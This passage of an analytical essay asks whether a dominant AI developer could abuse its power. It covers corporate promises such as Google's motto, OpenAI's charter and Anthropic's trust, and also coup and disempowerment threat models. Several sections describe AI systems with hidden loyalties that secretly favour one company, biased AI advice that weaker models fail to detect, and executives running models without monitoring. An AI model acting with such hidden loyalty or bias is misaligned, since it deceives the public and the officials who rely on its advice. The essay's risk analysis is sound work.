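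Both reviews could be right, because the average effect could stay near zero if power makes selfish people more selfish and generous people more generous. But combining studies doesn't correct a flaw that most of them share, and a volunteer who feels powerful for ten minutes is a poor substitute for a chief executive who has sought power and held it for years. The experiments don't show that dominance would corrupt a decent leader, though they give somewhat more support to the idea that it matters who the leader is.

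### What holds a company back

Customers can punish a supplier they no longer trust. Suppose a cut-off would earn a developer an extra $2 million a month, as in the top row of the earlier table, and its other customers bring in $200 million a month in profit. If they take just over 1% of that business elsewhere because they fear the same treatment, the developer loses money on the cut-off. This restraint is fairly strong while several developers sell similar models. It weakens as one becomes dominant, because customers who are just as angry have no similar model to switch to. They can still avoid building anything new that depends on the developer, but that takes much longer to hurt it.

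Employees have influence because few people can do their work. A company that needs a thousand researchers can't easily ignore a hundred who threaten to resign. Sutskever and Brockman doubted in 2017 that resignations would restrain a company close to AGI, and automation is a reason to share their doubt. If AI did most of the research, the company might need only a few dozen people and could choose the most loyal. Each of them would be harder to replace, though, and could still tell a journalist or a regulator what was happening. But fewer experts would be watching from outside. Korinek and Vipra report that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

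Investors have strong reason to stop a chief executive from losing money on a feud, but little reason to stop a cut-off that makes the company more valuable. Their influence is greatest while developers need outside money to buy chips. A dominant developer could fund its growth from profits, and would then have less need to listen to them.

Fear of regulators is the one restraint that dominance may strengthen, since competition law puts limits on dominant firms that smaller ones don't face. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that large technology companies were reportedly wary of buying AI start-ups because of regulatory scrutiny. That wariness did not stop Nvidia from agreeing in 2026 to buy Hugging Face for almost $13 billion. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that the US Justice Department is looking into whether the purchase could lock up an important route for distributing AI. The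 EU would not normally review the deal, because Hugging Face's annual revenue is only $150 million. The drug companies that kept their purchases just below the FTC's threshold also suggest that some firms respond to regulators by changing the size of a deal and going ahead.

Delay weakens this fear further. Suppose a company expects a 50% chance of a $10 billion penalty in six years, about as long as the Google search case has taken so far. If it could earn 15% a year on its money in the meantime, the expected penalty is equivalent to losing about $2.2 billion today, less than a quarter of the full amount. Automated research could make the delay matter even more, because a court might be unable to undo a lead the company had held for six years.

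## How much are mottoes and voluntary promises worth?

When courts are slow, a company's own promises might restrain it sooner. Google's "Don't be evil" is the best-known such promise, and it is old enough to compare with how Google has behaved since.

### "Don't be evil"

Search Engine Roundtable credits the phrase "Don't be evil" to Paul Buchheit, an early Google engineer, and Android Authority says it entered the company's code of conduct in 2000. Larry Page and Sergey Brin repeated it to investors in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter* in 2004, when the company first sold shares to the public. They wrote that Google would do better in the long run by doing good things for the world, even if it had to "forgo some short term gains".

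According to the same letter, Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, would have 37.6% of the votes, and executives and directors together would have 61.4%. The founders thought this control would protect Google's values from investors who wanted quick profits. It also meant outside shareholders couldn't hold the founders to the motto.

The passage under the motto included the narrower promise that Google did not accept payment for its search results. A reporter could have shown that Google had broken this promise by finding an advertiser who paid for a higher place in the results, but it's much harder to show that a company has been evil.

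In 2018 Google cut "Don't be evil" from the opening of its code of conduct but kept it in the last line, although people often say it deleted the motto entirely. Archived copies date the change to between 21 April and 4 May, and 9to5Google printed both versions. Google removed the first paragraph, which had explained the motto as giving users unbiased access to information, following the law, acting honourably and treating colleagues with respect. In the next paragraph it replaced the motto with a more general phrase about its values. The last line, which tells staff not to be evil and to speak up if they see something wrong, was still there in the January 2024 version. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already left the motto out of its own code in 2015 and told employees to "do the right thing" instead (Roberts, 2015).

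We can learn little from any of this about how Google treated its rivals. Google began paying Apple to be the only default search engine in 2005, when the motto was still at the top of Google's code of conduct. Rivals would have been wrong to rely on the motto then, and they had little reason to be alarmed when Google moved it in 2018.

### The pledge not to build weapons

In June 2018 Google made a promise whose breach would be easier to recognise. It had been analysing drone footage for the US military under a contract called Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and dozens resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and within days its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles.

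The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue: weapons, technologies likely to cause overall harm, surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose went against international law and human rights. Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions.

Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had co-written a letter against Google's military work, thought the weapons pledge was "really strong". He was less impressed by the surveillance clause and asked, "Who and what dictates the norm?" (Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*). CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not specify how Google would be accountable for following the principles.

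Google removed the whole list on 4 February 2025. Its *Responsible AI* said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition. Google promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of its work substantially outweighed the risks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

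Google's pledge not to use AI for weapons lasted six years and eight months. A ban on weapons is harder to quietly reinterpret than a vague promise, so Google had to delete the ban. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, could then compare the new page with screenshots of the old one.

### Cheap talk and four questions

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can enforce it. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a developer would treat its rivals fairly if it became dominant, and it then promises to do so. If 95% of fair developers and 90% of unfair ones would make that promise, Bayes' rule raises your estimate only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. If breaking the promise would hurt a developer so much that only 20% of unfair ones would make it, while 95% of fair ones still would, your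 estimate should rise to 83%.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard 1982 analysis showed that a listener can still learn something from cheap talk when the two sides' interests partly coincide. A developer that tells a start-up it has no plans to sell tax software may well be telling the truth, because it wants the start-up to keep buying its model. But a developer that did plan to sell tax software would gain even more from being believed.

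Withdrawing a promise can reveal more about a company's intentions than making it did. A company that never expects to build weapons loses nothing by keeping its pledge not to, and withdrawing the pledge brings bad headlines. When Google withdrew its pledge in 2025, it therefore suggested that it wanted the option of military work, which fits its stated wish to support national security.

Four questions help to separate a useful promise from a motto:

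1. Is it specific enough to be broken?
2. Would outsiders see a breach?
3. Who can enforce it?
4. Who can rewrite it?

Google's motto "Don't be evil" does badly on all four criteria. Its weapons pledge did well on the first, but outsiders often can't see military work, and only Google could enforce or rewrite the pledge. Current promises by AI developers vary more.

| Promise | Specific? | Breach visible? | Who can enforce it | Who can rewrite it |
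|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: avoid unduly concentrating power | No | Rarely | Nobody clearly | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Charter: assist a rival close to success | Partly | Only in an obvious case | Nobody clearly | OpenAI |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | Yes | Mostly | California's attorney general | The nonprofit's board, after giving notice |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | Mostly | The trustees | A large majority of shareholders |
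| Claude's constitution on illegitimate power | Partly | In public models | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Partly | In public models | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Safety frameworks | It varies | Seldom | Mostly the developer; California in part | The developer |

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI commits to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but doesn't define "unduly". It also makes the much more unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

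A company that kept this promise would help a rival instead of suppressing it. But OpenAI decides whether the rival is safety-conscious and how close it is. Suppose OpenAI gave Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself a 65% chance. It could reasonably say that Anthropic wasn't ahead, so the promise didn't apply. Anthropic might reverse these estimates, and then each company would still believe it was the leader. An agreement to stop competing could also raise the same antitrust problem as the proposed slowdown.

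OpenAI's newer principles, which Altman set out in April 2026, leave out the promise to step aside for a rival, according to a comparison on index.vn. However, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. OpenAI's June 2026 policy agenda repeats one of the new principles, a promise to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few" (OpenAI, 2026).

The Decoder points out that Altman's version of decentralisation means giving everyone access to AI, and that he doesn't mention having many competing providers. A monopolist could keep a promise of wide access by selling its model to every person on earth, and still cut off any company that tried to build a better one.

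OpenAI has changed its statement of purpose too. In 2016 a Microsoft presentation described OpenAI's goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares successive versions and shows that by 2024 OpenAI had cut the statement to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety. OpenAI says it owes its "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, but humanity has no way to sue over such a change.

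### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk did sue as a donor, having given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he filed a federal case in California, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit with open technology into a closed, profit-seeking business. The Daily Journal reported that his lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

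Much of the case depended on whether Musk had given OpenAI money for a specific purpose. Under the trust law that the judge applied, a gift to a charity for a specific purpose, such as medical research, creates a trust, but a gift for the charity's general purposes doesn't. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and would be open source. OpenAI said that he had attached no conditions to his money, that he had himself supported a for-profit company, and that he was now trying to hurt a competitor of xAI.

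Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" in March 2025, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). In January 2026 she ruled there was enough evidence for a jury to hear the case. Her order, reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, sets out much of that evidence.

In late 2017, after the quarrel over control of OpenAI, Altman and Brockman assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. Brockman wrote in his private notes that he didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk. OpenAI didn't create its for-profit subsidiary until March 2019. It then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the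 nonprofit's intellectual property to the subsidiary.

When Altman described his commercial plans to Microsoft in 2018, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

The jury never decided whether any of this breached a trust. After a three-week trial, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours on 18 May 2026 and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The main claim had a three-year time limit, so it failed if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk had wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the end of the for-profit company, according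 to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

So the verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI's mission binds it. The January order is more useful here. In it, the court accepted that a donor can sue over a mission if the donor attached a specific purpose to the gift, and noted that until the 1960s only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The order gives no such right to a start-up that loses access to OpenAI's models and has never given the charity anything.

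The time limit also favours a company that changes gradually, because the deadline may pass before a donor has enough evidence to sue. Murray and Andhov (2026) conclude in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's rules.

### The attorneys general

Public officials had more success than Musk. In 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business. More than 30 people, including legal experts, Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. Two of the signatories recount in Tech Policy Press that OpenAI then changed the plan and kept the nonprofit in control, citing the concerns of the attorneys general and civil society.

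The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out the new arrangement and is the closest of OpenAI's promises to a binding commitment. The nonprofit chooses the for-profit company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's consent.

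Oversight of OpenAI has limits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company, and most directors can sit on both boards, so the people supervising the business may be the people running it. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or hand over control, but this doesn't give the attorney general a veto, and an official who objected might have to go to court.

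The Charter gets less protection than the mission. OpenAI must *publish* the Charter, which it describes as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. But the agreement has no separate clause that requires OpenAI to assist anyone, and the duty to give notice doesn't mention changes to the Charter. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, still lists the promise to assist a rival among the safeguards that survived, which seems right on paper. A court would have to decide how far the duty to publish the Charter binds OpenAI to follow it.

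### Anthropic's trust and the rules for models

Anthropic has tried to solve a similar problem with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, eventually a majority, and those directors can replace the chief executive. But a large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic called the structure an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. A chief executive could use the same provision to escape the trustees if the investors agreed.

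The trust governs who makes decisions, so it works only if the directors are willing and able to act. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candour. Within five days, after pressure from Microsoft and most of the staff, Altman was back and most of the board had left. The trustees of a dominant and very profitable company could expect similar pressure. Anthropic's trustees also have no specific duty to protect its competitors, and they might see a rival's failure as good for safety.

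Both companies also publish rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares this to an employee refusing to break antitrust law. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the power comes from a fair process, whether courts or elections can check it, and whether people are acting openly.

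Outsiders can test this promise more easily than most promises. Anyone can ask a public version of Claude to help plan an illegal scheme against a competitor and see what it does. Outsiders can't test the models Anthropic keeps for itself, and Anthropic says some specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. Anthropic also writes the constitution, so it could remove the passage and train the next model without it.

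OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and dropped much of its detailed style guidance. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Relying on judgement is a reasonable way to handle unforeseen requests, but it makes breaches harder to prove. OpenAI also sets the firm boundaries that models must work within, so the Model Spec restrains the company only as far as it wants.

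A well-behaved model couldn't have prevented the cut-offs of 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's managers decided to stop supplying Windsurf, and they didn't need Claude's help to do it. A model's rules matter more when the company needs AI to do the work. If a manager asked Claude to read all competitors' prompts and list their unreleased products, a refusal would be an obstacle unless the manager could use another model or find several hundred employees willing to do it.

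### Safety frameworks and the companies' scores

Most frontier developers have also published safety frameworks describing the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Competition has weakened some of these frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

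Anthropic's first framework, in September 2023, included a promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it adopted a version without such a firm one-sided promise. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone while its competitors raced ahead. That argument is sensible, but it applied equally in 2023. If a company drops a promise because its rivals haven't made the same one, the promise was always conditional, whether or not the company said so. A dominant developer would lose that excuse, but it would also have fewer competitors to shame it into keeping its word.

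Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish these frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine equals less than seven minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its October run rate. Developers can still change their frameworks if they publish the new version and explain the change.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues measured how well sixteen companies had kept eight voluntary commitments. The commitments, made from 2023 onwards, included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and reporting what their systems could do. Wang and colleagues turned them into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met each item.

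OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero there, so the other five averaged about 54%.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. It may guard its model weights well and say nothing, since describing its defences could help thieves. Companies earn points for publishing, so OpenAI's 83% partly reflects how much it discloses. But customers and regulators can't check what a company keeps secret either, and they can't rely on a promise if they can't find out whether it was kept.

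A second study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025), scored the promises themselves. It rated twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from each of the others would have reached 52%. Most did not specify how much risk the company would accept, or which model abilities would make it pause development. Such frameworks do badly on the first of the four questions, because no one can show that a company has crossed a threshold it never stated.

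Neither study shows whether a developer would treat its rivals fairly, because neither set of promises covered that. The companies promised the White House that they would test for dangerous abilities and label AI-generated content, but they made no promise to keep supplying customers that became competitors or to keep those customers' prompts away from their product teams.

A cloud company or AI developer could make such a promise today. It could promise in its standard contract to give every customer a year's notice before ending access, let an outside auditor check who reads customers' data, and pay a fixed sum for each breach. A customer could then sue in its own name.

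### What a motto can do for staff and critics

The best defence of mottoes is that they attract people who believe them. An engineer who joined Google because of "Don't be evil" may object, or leave, when the company does something that seems evil. If the company needs many such engineers, it has something to lose by breaking the promise. Google even asks employees to speak up in the line it kept at the end of its code of conduct.

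Project Maven is good evidence for this. After staff protested, Google gave up the contract and adopted a specific pledge that lasted for years. Later in 2018, Google employees also objected to Dragonfly, a project to build a censored search engine for China, and the company abandoned it. Politicians and human rights groups opposed Dragonfly too, so the staff weren't solely responsible for ending it.

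Other protests failed. In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google fired dozens of those involved, saying they had disrupted its offices, and kept the contract. Nimbus was worth $1.2 billion, shared between Google and Amazon, while Google's part of Maven was reportedly worth about $9 million at first. Google also needed its staff's goodwill less in 2024, after large layoffs across the industry. Two cases aren't enough to separate these causes, but it seems likely that protest works best when the company would lose little by giving in.

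Staff can also use their power against the people who are supposed to guard the mission. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Many no doubt thought he was the best person to carry out the mission, but they also held stakes in the for-profit company, which was about to let employees sell shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion.

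Critics also use mottoes. Reporters could compare Google's 2025 principles with its 2018 ones, and opponents of OpenAI's restructuring could quote the company's founding purpose to two attorneys general. The OpenAI quotations mattered because the attorneys general could have gone to court. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), EPIC similarly accused Google of breaking its promise, but Google did not restore the pledge, and no official had the power to make it do so.

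A competitor cannot count on a dominant company's employees to defend it. The Maven petition was about killing people, and few employees feel as strongly about a rival's API access. Employees did not stage a comparable public revolt after Anthropic's withdrawal from Windsurf or OpenAI's notice to Cursor. Many employees of AI developers own shares in their employer, so they may profit when a competitor fails, and some believe that the world is safer if their company wins.

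## Could a dominant AI company gain political power?

A company that cheated its customers and crushed its rivals would still have to pay taxes and obey the courts. Some writers on AI think a company with a long enough lead might escape both obligations, or might end up choosing the government.

A dominant developer would have a milder kind of power over people well before it could gain power over a government. If most employers sorted job applications with the same model, an applicant it misjudged would meet the same mistake at nearly every company. Marciniak argues that concentrated power is most troubling when people can't understand a decision, negotiate, change provider or have someone review it. This power follows fairly directly from market power, but power over a government takes many more steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone doesn't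 show that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who predicts one also has to explain how the company's influence becomes harmful and why nobody manages to correct it.

### Decisive advantages and singletons

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls major matters such as taxes and territory. Either a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would be a singleton.

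In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a large enough lead in technology and other resources to achieve "complete world domination". A country or company could have this advantage without using it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and whether or not it could have conquered the world with them, it didn't try. Countries could also form a singleton (a single highest decision-making authority for the world) by treaty, without any of them having a decisive advantage.

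Bostrom thought a good singleton could prevent arms races and solve other problems that separate states can't. He thought the main danger was that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation. When an ordinary state is badly governed, its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. Nobody under a bad singleton would have those remedies, and it might last forever if its surveillance were good enough. Bostrom also thought that an organisation with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop rivals, including whole countries, from catching up.

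A company might gain political power just by selling AI. 80,000 Hours calls the extreme case "outgrowing the world". Suppose a company earns 1% of the world's income, more than any company does today, and doubles its income every year while everyone else's grows by 3%. It would have half the world's income after about seven years and 99% after about fourteen. But no company of that size has grown nearly that fast, and its home government would have years to react.

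Taking over a single country would require a much smaller advantage. Most of the recent work is about that possibility.

### Why rulers need other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy running. If enough of them refuse, the ruler falls or has to compromise.

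Davidson gave an example from Ghana in an August 2025 interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Officers seized power there, but so many parts of society were unhappy with their rule that the officers eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any of them were in mature democracies. Davidson explains the difference with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so in a crisis they try to join whichever side they expect to win. A general with a tenth of the army can succeed if the other soldiers believe that everyone else has already accepted the coup. In a country like the United States, soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, so a plotter can't easily create that belief.

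AI could remove this protection by replacing the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. A robot soldier would do whatever its makers trained it to do. If AI also did the work of officials and factory workers, a general strike would achieve little, and the new ruler could replace the supporters who had helped in the coup.

The argument assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. Its most extreme version also requires robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought said in 2025 that AI was far from this. Claude Mythos Preview has since shown how quickly AI's hacking ability can advance, but no country has replaced its army with robots.

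### Three risk factors, and which ones apply to a company

Forethought identifies three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier. The first is **an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader**. A head of state could argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and might get them approved on those terms. A company's chief executive has no such claim over an army, but could demand obedience from the AI systems that do the company's work. Those systems would be less likely to refuse unethical orders than the employees they replaced.

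The second is **hidden loyalty**. An AI system could seem to serve the government that bought it while secretly favouring someone else. Forethought thinks executives at AI companies pose the greatest risk because they control how the models are made. In 2025 it judged that nobody could easily build a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without being noticed. More advanced AI might make this easier, though detection methods would improve too.

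The third, **exclusive access to the strongest abilities**, fits a company best, because a developer has that access from the start, whereas a head of state would have to interfere with a developer to get it. Access could also narrow within the company, where many researchers now need the newest model to do their jobs. If AI did the research, a few executives might be the only people still using the newest model, and they could demand a version without the usual restrictions or monitoring.

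Davidson isn't sure whether a company or a head of state is more likely to attempt a coup. The company has better technology, but it would have to act in secret for years, and someone might invent a test that exposed the plot. An army would also use hundreds of different systems, and its contractors and security staff would be looking for foreign spies and faults. A head of state can do much of the work in public and claim a legitimate reason for each step.

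Forethought considers the danger much greater if one company is dominant, though it doesn't assume that one is. An army with two good suppliers could use one company's AI to check the other's. With a single leading developer, the army might have to buy its AI from the only company expert enough to inspect it.

In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a company replaces its whole workforce with AI and builds a huge industrial base. When the government brings an antitrust case to break it up, the chief executive uses the company's factories to seize power. The scenario is pure conjecture, but a government that waits until a company is overwhelmingly powerful may no longer be able to act against it.

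Asked in an interview how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson, a leading researcher on the subject, guessed about 10% and called the number "very made up". He reasoned that the plan had perhaps two difficult steps, each with a 40% chance, which would give 16%. Then he wondered whether the estimate should be higher, because either a company or a president might try. The guess suggests that he thinks a coup is unlikely but far from negligible. His estimate for companies alone would presumably be lower, since the 10% also covers presidents.

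### The models that outsiders can't see

A company could gain exclusive access to the most advanced AI without anyone planning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) from the safety laboratory Apollo Research, explains that the companies that build the most advanced systems will be the first to use them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out.

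They expect companies to keep models to themselves for longer as the models improve. AI researchers are among the scarcest and most expensive workers a developer has, so a model that can do their job may be worth more to the company in-house than as a product. Safe Superintelligence has said that its first product will be a safe superintelligence, so it would probably never release the models it builds along the way.

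A delay in release, like a lead over a rival, matters more if AI is speeding up research. In one of the report's examples, AI doubles the pace of research, so a company that released its models six months late would leave outsiders a year of normal progress behind.

Outsiders can usually follow AI progress by trying new products or watching companies build data centres, but a company that improved its software on its existing computers would give neither sign, so they might not notice its progress. Stix and colleagues worry that such a company could acquire abilities that normally belong to states, such as advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis, with no election or constitution to restrain it. A government might then come to depend on the company for important strategic work, which would give the company political influence even if nobody there had wanted it.

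Their evidence that companies already withhold models for long periods is thin, as they acknowledge, and the examples date from 2022 to 2024. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, which gave the company a commercial head start but no visible hold over the government. Companies also have reasons to reveal their models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and described its hacking ability even though it refused to sell the model widely. A company that needs investors will find it hard to keep its best work secret, though a dominant developer may not need them.

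### The story of Apex AI

80,000 Hours has written a scenario in which a company gains control without a coup. It calls the story made up and very stylised. The table shows which steps in the scenario have some support and which are conjecture.

| Date | What happens | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Apex AI builds AI that can do AI research as well as people, and progress becomes very rapid | Developers are working towards this; the very rapid progress is conjecture |
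| Within months | Rivals, including Chinese ones, make the same breakthrough | Plausible, since leads have usually closed |
| Soon after | The US government puts all American AI development under one council; Apex gets three of its nine seats and supplies its security systems and AI advisers | Conjecture, though a congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI |
| 2032 | AI companies provide most federal tax revenue | Conjecture, and very far from today |
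| 2032 | The president proposes to block Apex's merger with Paradox AI, then gives up | Conjecture |
| 2032–2035 | The council's AI systems subtly favour Apex, and weaker models can't detect it | Conjecture |
| 2035 | The American economy has tripled, and executives at Apex and Paradox shape every major decision | Conjecture; even counted from 2029, this needs growth of 20% a year |

The tax step shows how far this scenario is from the present. The federal government collected a little over $5 trillion in 2025. At the current corporate tax rate of 21%, AI companies would need profits of about $12 trillion, or roughly 40% of US GDP, to provide half of that. Smaller profits would be enough if Congress taxed the companies more heavily or if unemployment had already reduced what workers paid in taxes.

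The turning point is the merger, which would give one company 60% of the computing power used to train and run American AI. The president has good reason to stop it, but the council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause the economy to collapse and China to overtake the United States. Members of the public ask their own AI advisers, most of which run on Apex's or Paradox's models, and hear that the merger is in the national interest.

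This would work only if nearly everyone lacked a good independent source of advice. A strong third developer, a capable open-weight model or a group of stubborn economists might be enough to expose the bias. The scenario is therefore more believable if one or two companies dominate AI than if five compete.

Biased AI advice is the easiest part of the story to imagine. Davidson accuses Musk of changing Grok's instructions so that it promotes political views Musk likes. People can spot a crude bias in a public chatbot by comparing its answers with those of other chatbots. A slight bias in advice that only nine council members see would be harder to spot.

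### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose political influence slowly, without anyone seizing power, as governments depend less on their labour and taxes. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in a January 2025 paper.

Forethought compares this with the "resource curse". Governments that rely on oil money are often less accountable than those that have to tax their people. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from what ordinary people earn and spend, a bad policy that cuts their incomes by a tenth costs it 8% of its revenue. If AI companies provided 90% of the revenue and ordinary people 10%, the same policy would cost it 1%. A threat by the AI companies to move abroad would alarm the government far more.

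But a government has other reasons to care about its citizens. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy before it found the oil. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are careful not to offend them, because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes the counterargument that people could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. 80,000 Hours answers that elections may come too slowly to matter if AI changes the economy within a year or two, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort the vote.

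It's also unclear who would receive the money. *How to Count AIs* says there is a good chance that, as things stand, it would go to the few companies that own the technology, but that the question is hard and depends on how strongly buyers and sellers in several markets respond to price changes. The more easily customers can switch between AI suppliers, the more of the gain will reach them as lower prices.

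The timing is just as uncertain. In one large survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116. The two questions seem almost equivalent, so the 69-year gap suggests that researchers don't have firm views about either.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to prevent than a coup in one way, because nobody has to break a law. Claude's constitution tells the model not to help anyone take power illegitimately, but a company that sells useful software and pays its taxes does nothing illegitimate. However, gradual disempowerment would probably take decades, which makes it easier to prevent because voters could watch it happening. While they still had influence, they could tax AI companies more heavily or give every citizen a share of the profits.

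### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. 214 of the experts completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

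For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An expert who thought a risk would probably do moderate harm but might be disastrous could put 60 points on the middle level and 10 on the highest. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new precautions before late 2030, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

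The experts ranked the centralisation of power fourth of the 24 risks for expected severity. The table shows the top five without new precautions.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive pressure to cut corners | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| **Centralisation of power** | **3.47** | **18.0%** |
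| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The differences in severity are too small to mean much. Centralisation of power ranked third among these five by likelihood of catastrophe, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.1 to 24.8%. Practical precautions lowered the estimate to 11%, leaving it one of only five risks above 10%. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often also best placed to capture its benefits. Of all respondents, 23.5% named centralisation of power among their three greatest concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

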